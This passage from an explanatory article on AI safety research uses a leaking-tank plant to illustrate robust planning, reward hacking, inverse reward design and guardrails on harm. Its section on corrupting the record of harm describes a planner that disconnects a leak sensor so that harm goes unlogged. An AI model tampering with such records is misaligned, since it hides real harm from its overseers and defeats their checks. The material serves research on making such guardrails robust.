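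A larger set can help by accident if a leak also affects something in the score. Suppose a leak stops production and reduces output by 8. A set that allows leak chances up to 0.6 then lowers the worst-case score for high pressure to 5.2, and the planner chooses normal pressure. If a leak reduces output by only 3, the planner chooses high pressure even when the set includes a model in which a leak is certain.

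A specification gap can also cause a gap in the model. Wang and colleagues point out that some world models learn to predict only what matters for the task, and may omit facts that matter for safety. If the score ignores leaks, such a model may not represent them. Adding leaks to the score later would then have no effect until someone retrained the model.

### Tracing an accident to its source

After a leak, investigators need to know which part of the system to repair. Wang and colleagues attribute a failure to the earliest stage where something relevant to safety went wrong, and treat later errors as consequences of that one. The next table applies their rule to the plant.

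| What the records show | Where the failure began |
|---|---|
| The training data contained no high-pressure runs, so the model predicted no leak | Data |
| The data covered high pressure, but the model still predicted no leak | Prediction |
| The model predicted the leak, but the score had no term for it | Evaluation |
| The planner chose normal pressure, but a valve responded too late | Action |

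The leak looks the same in all four cases. To tell the cases apart, investigators need the predictions, the scores of the rejected plans and a log of what the equipment did. Wang and colleagues found that studies of real systems often lack these intermediate records.

A score that includes a hazard but limits it in the wrong way is also a failure of evaluation. For example, a limit of one liter spilled per day on average allows a spill of 1,000 liters every 1,000 days. Designers who want to prevent large spills need to limit the size of each spill.

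### Rewriting a model error as a reward error

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two reward functions hackable if, in the same world, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. It proves that any exploitable pair of models can be recast as a hackable pair of reward functions.

The construction uses visit counts. Let F(π, s, a) be the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s in the true world, with later visits discounted. The value of π is the sum of each visit count times its reward. Now suppose π is really better than π′, but the model prefers π′. Define a new reward

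r′(s, a) = F(π′, s, a) − F(π, s, a)

In the true world, the value of π′ under r′ exceeds that of π by

Σ [ F(π′, s, a) − F(π, s, a) ]², summing over s and a

This sum is positive because two policies with different values must have different visit counts. So π ranks higher under the original reward, and π′ ranks higher under r′.

In the plant, π is normal pressure and π′ is high pressure. Without discounting, r′ gives 1 for choosing high pressure, −1 for choosing normal pressure, 0.2 for ending the day with a leak and −0.2 for ending it with an intact tank. High pressure then has a value of 0.88 and normal pressure a value of −1.2. No designer would write a reward with a bonus for leaks. The construction also requires knowing the true world and both policies, so designers can't use it to find an error they don't already know about.

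The converse fails, because some hackable pairs of reward functions can't result from an error in the world model. Suppose one reward function gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes action 1, and another gives a reward of 1 whenever it takes action 2. The agent can either always take action 1 or always take action 2. With γ = 0.9, these policies have values of 10 and 0 under the first reward function, and 0 and 10 under the second, so the pair is hackable. But neither reward depends on the state, so changing the transition probabilities in the world model can't change either ranking.

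A model error can produce the same behavior as the plant's specification gap. A planner that omits leaks from its score makes the same choice as one that counts leaks but predicts that they never happen. But only the second planner benefits from a larger set of transition models. The theorem that reversals are almost unavoidable on large sets of policies applies to both kinds of flaw.

### Planning for the worst reward

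The obvious extension is to let the adversary choose the reward as well. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reward-robust planning, in which the agent assumes that the unknown reward lies in a prescribed set and looks for

max over π of [ min over r in the set of the value of π under r ]

The one-line proof of the worst-case guarantee works here too, provided that the true reward is in the set. If the plant's designers allow the cost of a leak to be anything from 0 to 60, the worst-case value of high pressure is 10 − 0.2 · 60 = −2, and the planner chooses normal pressure. If they vary only the price of the output, no reward in the set includes the cost of a leak, and the planner chooses high pressure.

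Designers can't learn which rewards belong in the set by collecting more data about the tank. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish uncertainty about the world from specification uncertainty, which comes from not having spent enough time and effort writing something down. They assume that designers could in principle specify their own preferences, so they treat uncertainty about the reward as purely specification uncertainty.

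One way to build the set is to start from an imperfect reward, called a proxy, and include every reward that correlates with it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, measure the correlation ρ over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. They rescale the proxy to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 there. If a new policy has an average proxy reward of m, its true improvement over the reference policy is at least

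ρm − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − m²)

where χ² is the chi-square divergence between the two policies' visits, and the unit is one standard deviation of the true reward. With m = 1 and χ² = 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.46 if ρ is 0.9, but −0.37 if ρ is 0.5. A high proxy score is therefore reassuring only if the proxy is good or the new policy stays close to the reference.

The theorem assumes that the true reward is in the set and that the new policy goes only where the reference policy goes. Elsewhere the correlation places no limit on the reward, so the adversary can make it arbitrarily bad. If the reference policy never causes leaks, planning for the worst case rules them out even if nobody mentions them, but it also rules out everything harmless that the reference policy never does. In five test environments, Liu and colleagues got better worst-case rewards than with an earlier method that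 penalizes departures from the reference policy.

### Reading a reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in those situations. Their method assumes that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp( β · true value of the behavior that the written reward produces in training )

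where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over true rewards.

In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt to grass. The training map has no lava, so the designer forgets to penalize it. Any penalty or bonus for lava would have led to the same behavior in training, so the posterior remains highly uncertain about lava's value. If the possible values are −50, 0 and 50 with equal probability, a planner that averages them treats lava as worth 0. The proposed planner instead samples rewards from the posterior and chooses the route with the best worst case. In tests, a robot using this planner largely avoided lava that a robot following the written reward drove through.

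Choosing the worst reward separately at every step worked much better than choosing it once for the whole route, even though separate choices are more pessimistic, as with rectangular sets. A single sampled reward rarely gives a bad value to every dangerous terrain, but when the choices are separate, each terrain needs only one sample that gives it a bad value.

Worst-case planning over rewards also has the problem that its choice can depend on where each reward's zero point is set. Suppose Action 1 is worth 10 under one reward and 5 under another, while Action 2 is worth 4 and 6. Action 1 has the better worst case, 5 to 4. Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change which action that reward favors, so we can subtract 4 from the first reward and 6 from the second. Action 1 is then worth 6 and −1, Action 2 is worth 0 under both, and the planner switches to Action 2.

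The designers therefore have to choose a reference point, a behavior that counts as 0 under every reward. If the reference point is staying at the starting position, a very uncertain robot tends to stay there, which is a poor choice where inaction is dangerous. Using the average behavior from training worked best in the tests, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. In their example, a robot describes terrain by its red, green and blue values, and its reward is a weighted sum of the three. Orange lies halfway between red and yellow, so if red and yellow terrain are both worth 1, orange lava must also be worth 1, and no reward in the set can penalize it. The robot also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a giant pot of gold, and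 the researchers expect it will need to ask the designer about them.

### What counts as harm

A guardrail can apply the same reasoning to the meaning of "harm". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail that considers a distribution over plausible interpretations of a safety specification. If the plant's planner proposed draining a damaged tank into a river, this guardrail would evaluate the plan under different plausible interpretations of "harm".

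| Reading of "harm" | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Injury to a worker | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| Injury to anyone | 0.35 | 0.002 |
| Injury to anyone or lasting damage to wildlife | 0.05 | 0.9 |

The average probability of harm across the readings is 4.6 percent. With a limit of 5 percent, a guardrail that uses this average approves the plan, but one that uses the most pessimistic reading rejects it. If no reading includes wildlife, the highest estimate is 0.2 percent and both guardrails approve the plan. Worst-case planning protects only against the readings and world models in the set.

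In their theory of LawZero's guardrail, Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of the harmful event to people, because they consider it a normative decision. They require the posterior to represent the uncertainty about what a safety-relevant statement means, a condition they call semantic coverage.

Learning may not remove the ambiguity. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most sources of data about human preferences can't identify a unique reward function, even with infinite data. People also disagree about whether some borderline cases are harmful. The guardrail may therefore have to keep considering several readings of the specification indefinitely, and stay more cautious as a result.

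Designers can avoid listing every hazard by writing a rule that is stricter than safety requires. For example, "nothing except the finished product may leave the site" forbids leaks without mentioning them. But it also forbids releasing harmless steam, and it doesn't cover an explosion that injures workers on the site.

### Corrupting the record of harm

The distinction between prediction and specification becomes less clear when the system learns about harm from a record that the planner can change. Suppose the guardrail learns about leaks from a sensor's log. A planner whose objective favors high pressure could disconnect the sensor, and the log would then show no leak whether or not one occurred.

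Bengio and colleagues compare two theories that could explain the log. In the theory of real harm, an entry appears when harm has occurred, and in the theory of recorded harm, an entry appears when the recording process reports harm. The theories are otherwise identical, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities never changes while the recording process works. The guardrail therefore cannot use accurate data, however much it has, to determine which theory describes what the designers care about.

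Bengio and colleagues show that a credible-set guardrail can keep both theories in its set for as long as the recording process hasn't failed, with a probability that approaches 1 as α approaches 0. If the theory of real harm also counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail's highest estimate will flag the first action that would tamper with the record, and the system could then try to avoid it.

Like their other bounds, this protection depends on the theory of real harm having a nonzero prior. That theory must also treat tampering itself as harm. If it counts only leaks, the guardrail may allow the planner to disconnect the sensor. Suppose the chance of a leak is then 1 percent per day. The theory of real harm predicts an entry on 1 percent of days, and the theory of recorded harm predicts none. After about 460 days without an entry, the odds have shifted a hundredfold toward the theory of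 recorded harm, even if the tank never leaked.

A single false entry can have the same effect. Suppose the tank leaks and the log reads "no leak". The theory of real harm might have given that entry a probability of 1 percent, and the theory of recorded harm 100 percent. If the two were equally likely before and no other theories remain, the theory of real harm falls to about 1 percent, and a guardrail with α = 0.05 drops it. From then on, the guardrail treats unrecorded leaks as harmless. The result gives no protection after the first failure, whether the planner or an ordinary fault caused it. Bengio and colleagues also leave open how to produce reliable data about harm.

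A guardrail can corrupt the log when it overrides the planner's action. Suppose the planner proposes opening a valve, the guardrail keeps it closed, and the log pairs the proposed action with the result, "no leak". Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained on such pairs learns to attribute outcomes to actions that were never carried out. Here it would learn that opening the valve is safe, so the log has to record the action the equipment carried out.

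Dalrymple and colleagues suggest making deliberate tampering harder to hide by using sensors that erase their own cryptographic keys when someone interferes with them. A disconnected or altered sensor then can't sign a "no leak" entry, and the guardrail can treat the missing signature as a warning. But a tamper-resistant sensor on the tank still can't detect a leak from a pipe that has no sensor.
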